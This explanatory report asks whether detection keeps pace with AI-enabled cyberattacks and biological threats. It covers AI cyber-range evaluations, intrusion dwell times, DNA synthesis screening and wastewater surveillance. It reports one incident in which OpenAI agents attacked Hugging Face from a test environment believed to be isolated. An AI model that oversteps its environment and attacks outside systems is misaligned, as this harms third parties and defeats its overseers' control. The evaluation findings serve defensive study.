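Bono calls this sharing, in which one detector's discovery alerts another, "signal cross-correlation." The term is easy to confuse with the correlated failures in Lohn's 2019 model, in which one trick defeats both detectors. A company can have shared signals and correlated failures at once. If every detector relies on the same pool of warnings, an attacker who learns to stay out of that pool may escape them all.

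The result is theoretical, and Bono estimates none of its quantities from real attacks. He treats γ as given, leaves out the cost of achieving it, and assumes that all surfaces are alike. Sharing would help most between organisations, since some campaigns are visible only across many victims, but each contributor receives only part of the benefit. Bono argues that companies will therefore share too little, though he does not derive this from his model. When an attacker enters through a trusted supplier, as happened with the software company SolarWinds, sharing cannot reveal the initial compromise and can only help defenders notice what the attacker does next.

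### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe give another reason for long-run optimism about defence. They argue that if attackers and defenders both keep investing more, the growth will favour attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any flaw that he has found and the defender has missed. If each finds 10%, there should be about nine such flaws (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each finds 50%, there should be about 25. At 90% the number falls back to about nine, and at 100% it is zero. An article in War on the Rocks describes the same end point, where the defender has found every flaw that can be found and nothing is left to exploit.

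Early investment by both sides helps attackers because they can concentrate on gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much. The same reasoning probably applies to monitoring. If a company watches only half its machines, intruders can use the other half until it watches those too.

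This argument holds only if the defender can eventually cover the whole target. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may meet their conditions but missile defence probably does not. Software meets them only if it doesn't change, and Murphy and Stone point out that companies add features, suppliers change the underlying code, and repairs can introduce new flaws. If AI produces new software faster than it checks the old, the defender may never reach the part of the curve that favours defence.

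The defender also has to keep investing. If attackers go from finding 30% of the flaws to finding 90% while the defender stays at 30%, the number of usable flaws per 100 rises from 21 to 63. Even if the argument is right about the long run, it doesn't show when the turning point will come, and the damage before then could be severe.

### The leading developers' head start

Defenders might avoid the worst of that period if they get the best AI first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developers who spend most on computing power usually get it first. Better chips and algorithms keep making it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

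This progress has two effects. More people can afford a capability that used to be expensive (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and may have moved further ahead by the time others catch up. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors a "critical period." In that time, developers could warn governments and use their own models to find and repair flaws that attackers would later exploit with weaker models.

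The critical period can disappear if a developer releases a model's parameters or a thief steals them. Its length therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A developer can also waste the period by failing to test for a dangerous capability, which may then be discovered only after the public, including attackers, has the model. Some capabilities may not require a leading developer. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The lead can also shrink when a task has a performance ceiling, because others can catch up once the leaders reach it. The leaders could still keep some of their advantage by running more copies of their models than anyone else.

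Even a much better model may miss what a worse one finds. In the longer 2025 paper, Lohn imagines a defender's AI that closes a million openings and an attacker's AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker can get in if even one of the thousand is not among the million, but has no way in if all of them are. A head start is therefore worth much more when the leaders' discoveries include those that attackers will make later.

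Defences must also reach the people who need them before the dangerous capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues note that AI developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that some of those tools would need access to sensitive networks or private communications. In some fields, better AI might not produce a defence at all. For example, a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Where attackers have such a large advantage, Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to restrict the capability before it spreads.

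## Is detection keeping pace with AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Lohn's models suggest that defenders can withstand many more attacks but would struggle if attackers sped up and detection did not. Cyberattacks are the best place to check this because both sides are measured. Government testers record how well AI models attack practice networks, and security companies record how long real intruders went unnoticed.

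### How quickly AI is getting better at attacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then uses a model's success rates to calculate the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes.

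In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In May, AISI could not tell whether they had begun a faster trend, and its list of publications shows no newer estimate up to late October.

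The tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them. Experts have also timed only about a third of the tasks, so the other times are estimates. Still, leaving out any single model moves the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research group that measures software tasks in a similar way, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

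AISI's trend is better evidence about the number of capable attackers than about how little time defenders have. A model that can do longer tasks can carry an attack further before it needs a skilled human, so more people could attempt one. But the attacks would not necessarily be faster, because a model that can do 12 hours of an expert's work might take one hour or 20 to do it.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges," simulated company networks in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed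 to complete.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

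### What the tests leave out

Schwartau's condition for time-based security was P > D + R, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and response combined. AISI's ranges measure only P. Zero Energy, a simulated company, had software on its machines to block suspicious activity, but no person or AI responded to alerts. The earlier ranges had no such software, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms, so stealth gave them no advantage. If Zero Energy had been real, its defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice and remove the intruder in a typical run, and about five in the fastest.

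Some features of Zero Energy made it easier than a real target. AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards, switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and used security updates from before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without login credentials. But AISI says that bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

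The security lab Irregular tests models on real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences in place. It plants no flaws and gives no hints, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains. These targets held up better than AISI's ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
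|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on hard targets than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are probably rough. Irregular has to estimate them before any model tries the target. But the improvement from one model to the next is large at every level except the highest.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC found that attacks by current AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In November the FBI described the same weakness in ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI models to automate break-ins. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* adds that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, such as an administrator's powers, in under three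 hours. Even if defenders detected such an intrusion immediately, they would have less than three hours to respond before the attacker gained that access.

### How long real intruders go unnoticed

Much of the available data on detection comes from security companies, which see mainly their own customers and have products to sell. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes a yearly report on its cases. Most of the figures below are from Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. The 2015 figure is from Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a short summary of that report.

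| What Mandiant measured | Earlier years | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from break-in to discovery | 146 days (2015), 11 days (2024) | 14 days |
| Share of cases in which the victim noticed first | 43% (2024) | 52% |
| Median time from break-in to hand-off to a second criminal group | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |

Investigators measure time to discovery by counting the days from the earliest evidence of an intruder until someone noticed. It has fallen a lot since 2015, but better detection may explain only part of the fall, because faster criminals can also shorten it. Extortionists who encrypt a company's files usually leave a ransom note. If the note appears two days after the break-in, the case counts as a discovery in two days, even though the defender didn't notice the intruder before the files were encrypted.

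The recent rise from 11 days to 14 is just as hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes it largely to intruders who hide for long periods in routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network, where the usual monitoring software often does not run. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers. But finding more long-hidden intruders can raise the median even as detection improves. Suppose a firm investigates five break-ins that went unnoticed for 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 days, a median of 10. If better monitoring then uncovers two more that lasted 300 and 400 days, the median becomes 20.

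Undiscovered break-ins never enter the data. If defenders find half of all break-ins within a week and never find the rest, the recorded median time to discovery will be under a week. Companies also delete records investigators need. Kutscher notes that many keep logs for 90 days, while intruders using one malicious program stayed for nearly 400. By then, the evidence of how and when they got in may be gone.

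Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand their access to a second group that steals data or demands a ransom. The hand-off figure measures how long that transfer takes, which is narrower than how quickly an intruder spreads through a network. In 2022, defenders who noticed a minor infection typically had more than eight hours before the second group took over. Now the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports a figure closer to the speed of spread. Elastic, another security company, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

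Mandiant also estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited a flaw a mean of seven days before the software's maker released a patch. Kutscher concludes that exploitation before a patch is routine, but the mean alone doesn't show that. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be the same. A median would be more informative. When attackers do exploit a flaw before the patch exists, even a company that installs every update immediately has to rely on other protections or on detecting the intrusion.

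The data on attacks and detection also cover different periods. Mandiant's figures end in 2025, but the big jumps on AISI's ranges came in 2026. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. The figures are therefore a baseline for judging detection of AI-enabled attacks. In November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous incidents involving AI attack tools, but did not say how many.

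In one case with public dates, OpenAI's agents, AI models acting without step-by-step human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, so it detected the attack within five days of its start, and perhaps much sooner, since a company may notice an intrusion before announcing it. OpenAI took until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, to find that its own agents were probably responsible, even though they came from its own test environment, which Woodward and Rogoyski say it had believed to be isolated.

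### What AI does for defenders

AI can find software flaws before attackers do. The best measurement of this comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in 2025. Teams built AI systems to search software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 77% of these flaws and patched 61%. The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate that the systems missed 23%, which isn't possible with real software. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

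Defenders leave attackers more flaws to use when they don't patch everything they find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find 77% of them. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can still use about 18 (100 × 0.77 × 0.23). If the defender repairs only 61 of the 100, the attacker can use about 30. The attacker may well use a similar AI system and find exactly the same 77 flaws as the defender. Then repairing all 77 would leave the attacker none to use, while repairing only 61 would leave 16 that the defender already knew about.

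AI has also found flaws in working software. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in the SQLite database engine, and fixed it before release. In 2026, AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for faulty settings in a test version of its research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. These results show that the method works outside contests, but the total number of flaws is unknown, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

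Fixing software flaws is probably now harder than finding them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Each fix also has to reach every affected machine.

AI might also help with the alerts that security teams struggle to answer. According to MeriTalk, Elastic found that two-thirds of these teams lose a full day each week combining data from disconnected tools. Elastic executive John Harmon says AI agents could take over this work and help sort the alerts. If the lost day is one in five, recovering all of it would give analysts 25% more time for other work, which would be useful but nowhere near enough if the number of attacks doubles. Larger gains would require AI to judge alerts and shut out intruders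 by itself, and then a false positive could lock staff out of a system they need.

Some defenders have had trouble using the best models because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates before OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version.

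### Well-defended targets

Zero Energy suggests that strong security settings alone may not keep out the best models. If so, well-defended organisations will depend more on detecting and removing intruders. Haigh says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But there was no such team, so the results aren't evidence either way. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test this much better.

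Results from real campaigns are somewhat reassuring. The security company CrowdStrike says that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is a known success rate of under 5%. The other targets may not have detected the attack, because an attempt can fail against an up-to-date server without anyone noticing. The attackers may also have compromised organisations that CrowdStrike does not know about. At the same rate, attacks on 10,000 targets would result in about 450 break-ins.

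A well-defended organisation can also be exposed through a weaker supplier. In October 2026, attackers used ARTEX in an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. From there, iAfrica reports, they tried to reach the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations and compromised at least 162. Each may have had good defences, but the attackers came through a company it already trusted.

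For well-defended organisations, there is no clear sign that detection has fallen behind, but also no good evidence that it is keeping pace. If Mandiant's customers are typical, these organisations noticed more of their own break-ins in 2025 than in 2024. They are probably weakest at detecting long, quiet intrusions. The median time to detect espionage was 122 days, which is far too slow for a company whose secrets an intruder can copy in an afternoon.

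### Poorly defended targets

Many organisations have survived with weak security because attacking them was not worth the effort. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled attackers are scarce and leave most vulnerable companies alone. Suppose a break-in takes $20,000 of skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average. A criminal who wants money will not attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,800. For comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, though a real attack would have other costs, such as getting into the network.

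These companies may also be slow to respond to the change. Murphy and Stone say such companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Some of the damage falls on other people, such as customers whose personal details the thieves publish, and the company is rarely liable for it. A company could therefore spend what makes sense for itself and still leave the public badly exposed.

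Criminals may soon have access to models as capable as today's best. AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But the gap is wider for some tasks. In a 41-task test of writing attacks on a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

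Weak defenders benefit when a large supplier makes its products safer, and a small business that relies mainly on cloud services may get much of its protection that way. Standard measures such as installing updates and taking unneeded systems off the internet should also still work, because AI attack tools, according to CISA, change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques or the flaws they exploit.

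But those measures now have to work much faster. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours. Only about a third of businesses in the UK survey cited earlier had even a two-week target. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly effective against old services, supplier portals and other systems that receive little attention. Those are probably also the systems where alerts go unread.

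Haigh considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK organisations' networks without human help. Detection at poorly defended organisations is probably already too slow for the fastest attacks. An intruder that gets in at 6pm has 15 hours if nobody checks the alerts until 9am the next day, and 63 hours if it gets in on a Friday and nobody checks until Monday. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours for Zero Energy.

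## Is detection keeping pace with biological threats?

Cyberattacks happen every day, so defenders can count the ones they find, but deliberate biological attacks are too rare to provide much data. The next best way to assess detection is to trace the steps of a hypothetical attacker and ask who could notice them. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic might ask an AI model for advice, order synthetic DNA, spend weeks or months in a laboratory, and then infect the first victims.

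### Questions to an AI model

The more the answers help, the more it matters whether anyone notices such questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best public evidence on how much they help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

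Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

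Suppose the number of capable attackers rose by the same factor of 1.4. To keep the number who get through constant, a detector that misses 10% of them would have to cut its miss rate to about 7%, or to about 4% if the true factor were at the top of the range. Either improvement would be far easier than offsetting a hundredfold increase.

But the trial is too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. A real attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks, though, and one with scientific training would be better at telling good advice from bad. Bengio and colleagues say experts still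 disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

No published trial of this kind appears to have tested the much stronger models of 2026. Written tests are a poor substitute. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, according to Bengio and colleagues. Yet o3 was one of the models available to Hong's participants, and they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

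Developers have mostly responded with precautions. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. A Google DeepMind model also triggered the company's early warning for chemical and biological risks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had definitive evidence that its models posed this danger, so their decisions are better evidence of their uncertainty than of the size of the risk. Ruling out such help is presumably harder for the 2026 models.

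A developer can monitor its own chatbot's users, but specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins and other molecules, have much less protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools was therefore both risky and free for anyone to copy. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal for tiered access, under which legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data, but this would not restrict tools and data that people have already downloaded.

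### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company a text file of the sequence they want. Bengio and colleagues think using synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, so the companies that sell it are an important checkpoint.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how a provider screens orders by comparing each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the provider finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many providers follow a common procedure through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but membership is voluntary. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale, so a company that skips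 it can win business from those that don't.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by then. Current performance is presumably below these targets.

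If 80% of providers screened orders and 90% of those did it well, an order sent to a random provider would meet an effective check 72% of the time. But an attacker who knew which providers were weak would order from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep it unclear which companies might let a dangerous order through. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt estimates that screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, but only if it is secure and universal.

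Comparison with a database works best when a threat resembles something already in it, but AI can redesign a protein so that it looks unfamiliar. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025), a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers, tested screening software on redesigned proteins. The software missed thousands of them before an update. Afterwards, it caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

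This is an encouraging case of detection catching up, partly because researchers found the weakness themselves and worked with the companies to fix it. But the proteins were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked, and the 97% applies only to the designs in the test. According to an expert comment from the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, screeners will face the harder problem of predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous.

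Updating the databases is risky because attackers can also learn from a public list of hazards. Esvelt suggests that a scientist who discovers a new hazard should report it privately to the people who run the screening system. They would add it to the database along with many plausible decoys, so that someone who saw the list could not tell which entries were real.

### Who has to screen

No US law yet requires every provider of synthetic DNA to screen. A new federal policy covers federally funded science, but Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone else, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. A bill introduced in the Senate in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would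 Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A California bill would impose similar requirements there.

The federal screening standard is also changing. From 13 October 2026, providers were due to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences do not resemble anything on a government list. This should help with redesigned proteins if companies know which functions to look for. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the government had still not issued its promised guidance eleven days before the deadline.

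The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding EU rules in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen in order to sell to American customers. Companies with no interest in the US market would not have that incentive, so some gaps would probably remain.

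### Laboratory work

An attacker who obtained the DNA would still have to do the kind of work that most of Hong's participants failed at. This could take months, which in principle gives defenders plenty of time. But the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has no inspectors comparable to the IAEA's. Some countries vet people who handle the most dangerous pathogens, but the vetters may never learn of someone who works elsewhere with ordinary equipment.

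Esvelt describes a worrying precedent in which a virologist with graduate training joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons programme in 1990, and remained active until his arrest in 1995. A single case from the 1990s is weak evidence of how often such work goes unnoticed today, but five years is far longer than any time limit defenders set themselves for an outbreak.

AI could make this stage easier or harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment. If attackers used automated laboratories owned by others, the owners would have a record of the attackers' instructions. If AI instead helped people work alone with cheaper equipment, fewer people would be around to notice. At this stage, Esvelt mainly wants intelligence agencies to monitor links between people with the necessary skills and extremist groups that would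 accept mass death.

### The first infections

A doctor or nurse who sees an unusual illness is often the first to notice an epidemic. The 7-1-7 review showed that detection often takes more than a week. It may take even longer if the illness looks like flu, or if people spread it long before they feel ill, as with HIV. Some countries also test wastewater for particular viruses. These tests are very sensitive, but they don't detect other viruses.

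Pathogen-agnostic surveillance tries to avoid this problem. Every day or week, a laboratory sequences a large random selection of the genetic material in a wastewater sample. Software then looks for fragments whose share is growing exponentially, whether or not anyone recognises them. Every pandemic pathogen carries genetic material and spreads exponentially at some point, so Esvelt argues that neither an attacker nor a natural pandemic could evade such a system. Sampling aircraft is especially useful because a new pathogen will probably travel by plane. Laboratories could sequence samples from arriving flights' wastewater, cabin air filters, or flight crews.

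Esvelt estimated in 2022 that the United States could monitor the wastewater at all 328 of its ports of entry for under $1 billion a year, or about $3 million each. A basic global version covering major air hubs might cost tens of millions of dollars. Most of the money would go to sequencing, which he expected to keep getting cheaper. These estimates are for systems that governments could build and don't show how much of the world has such monitoring now.

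The price of a detection system means little without its sensitivity, and Esvelt's cost estimates do not specify how many people would already be infected when the alarm went off. Suppose that in a hypothetical city of one million people, when 10,000 are infected, one in ten million of the genetic fragments in the sewage comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about 100 from the virus, which may be enough to show a trend. When only 1,000 people are infected, it will see about ten, and it would have to read ten billion fragments to see 100. Detecting the outbreak at a tenth of the size therefore takes about ten times as much sequencing.

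False positives could also be a problem. Seasonal flu grows exponentially for a while, and so can harmless bacteria in a sewer. If the software tracks ten million patterns and wrongly flags one in a million each week, it will raise ten false alarms a week. Analysts could dismiss many by matching them to known organisms, and a pattern that appears at several airports at once deserves more attention. But after hundreds of false alarms, a government may hesitate to close an airport when an alarm is real.

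### What ten days are worth

If infections double every three days from a single case, they reach N after about 3 × log₂(N) days, which is about 30 days for 1,000 infections and 40 for 10,000. A system that is ten times more sensitive therefore detects the outbreak about ten days earlier. In the sewage example, gaining those ten days would require ten times as much sequencing.

| Infections when the alarm is raised | Starting from 1 case | Starting from 100 cases |
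|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | day 30 | day 10 |
| 10,000 | day 40 | day 20 |
| 100,000 | day 50 | day 30 |

The time gained from better detection depends on how fast the pathogen spreads. If infections doubled every six days, a tenfold improvement would gain 20 days, and if they doubled every two days, it would gain less than seven. If they doubled every three days, it would gain 10 days, but an attacker who infected 100 people at the outset would take away 20.

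The response also takes time. If it takes a week to start controlling an outbreak, infections will grow about fivefold in the meantime, from 1,000 to 5,000 or from 10,000 to 50,000. Tracing the contacts of 5,000 people is a huge task for a health service, and tracing those of 50,000 may be impossible.

By the same arithmetic, meeting the target of detection within seven days means noticing an outbreak at about five infections. Wastewater sequencing is very unlikely to detect five infected people in a large city, though an alert doctor might notice them if their illness were unusual enough. Sequencing is more useful as a second line of detection, for diseases that doctors would overlook.

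### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt's proposal starts with an estimate of how many people could assemble a virus from published instructions. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years, and he reckons that at least three times as many scientists in related fields have the same skills, which brings the total to 10,000. The country trains about a third of such scientists, which implies about 30,000 worldwide. In 2022, he thought they lacked only knowledge of a virus that would cause a new pandemic. He feared that well-meaning researchers would find such viruses and publish them.

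The first part of his plan is therefore to delay. He wants a treaty, which he compares to a ban on nuclear tests, against research that identifies pandemic-capable viruses. He also wants universal DNA screening and liability for catastrophic accidents. Delay would allow time to build the second part, the sequencing network. The third part is defence, mainly through better protective equipment and germicidal lighting.

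He gives vaccines a smaller role because they would arrive too late. Scientists can design one within a day of sequencing a virus, but governments' plans allowed 100 days to have it ready. A hundred days after South African scientists sequenced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. In the three-day example, cases would double 33 times in 100 days, enough for a single case to grow to more than the world's population if nothing slowed the spread. Vaccines would still arrive too late if the alarm came ten days earlier, so the value of an earlier alarm depends on having measures that work immediately.

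Esvelt co-founded organisations that develop screening and early-warning systems, so he has an interest in both. His count of 30,000 people includes anyone with the skill, whether or not they would want to use it. If one in a million of them tried each year, the rate in the earlier table, there would be an attempt about every 33 years. If AI gave the same ability to three million people, there would be about three a year. Hong's trial suggests that AI hadn't spread the ability this widely by mid-2025. Only nine of the 153 novices, counting those with and without AI, completed the core tasks, although Esvelt thought detailed instructions had largely removed the need for hands-on experience. The trial didn't test his claim about people with doctorates.

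Bengio and colleagues also report that one study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) from the research organisation RAND, finds that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may tilt the balance further towards offence. According to its subtitle, the study identifies and describes "high-level asymmetries," which differs from measuring a ratio of costs. The attacker's advantage may also be large for someone who wants to infect as many strangers as possible but small for someone who wants to harm a particular person without starting an epidemic.

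*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. Bengio and colleagues agree that AI may support early detection, rapid response and the search for treatments. AI could help identify false alarms from a sequencing network, but it cannot find a virus in a city where nobody takes samples.

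### Why late detection costs more than in cyber

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. The damage from an intrusion often stays within the company's network and those of its customers, but in the outbreak example, an extra 14 days multiplies the number of infections by about 25. Computer worms can also spread exponentially, but their victims can disconnect machines, patch them and restore files from a backup. An outbreak is harder to contain because people cannot isolate from one another for long, and the deaths it causes are irreversible.

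Catching the attacker also achieves less after a biological attack than during a cyberattack. Removing an intruder from a network may end the attack, but arresting someone who has released a pathogen does not stop the disease from spreading. The arrest might prevent a second release, and learning which pathogen was used would help doctors. This is a strong argument for detecting threats earlier, at the stage of DNA orders and laboratory work, even though most of the people examined at either stage will be innocent.

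For a fast-spreading pathogen, detection probably already fails the time test. The outbreak in the example would grow about 2,000-fold in the first third of a 100-day vaccine programme. The numbers test is harder to apply. The one good trial found at most a modest increase in what novices could do, but the models it tested are now more than a year old. Screening also still depends largely on which company receives the order.

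## How well do AI companies detect dangerous users?

Some people tell a chatbot that they want to hurt others long before they try. The company that runs the chatbot can then see their intent, which network defenders and DNA providers rarely can. But it has to find that conversation among those of hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom mean no harm, and then decide whether to tell anyone.

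### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, which sort conversations into categories such as threatening or harmless. Others compare files with known illegal ones or look for items on a blocklist.

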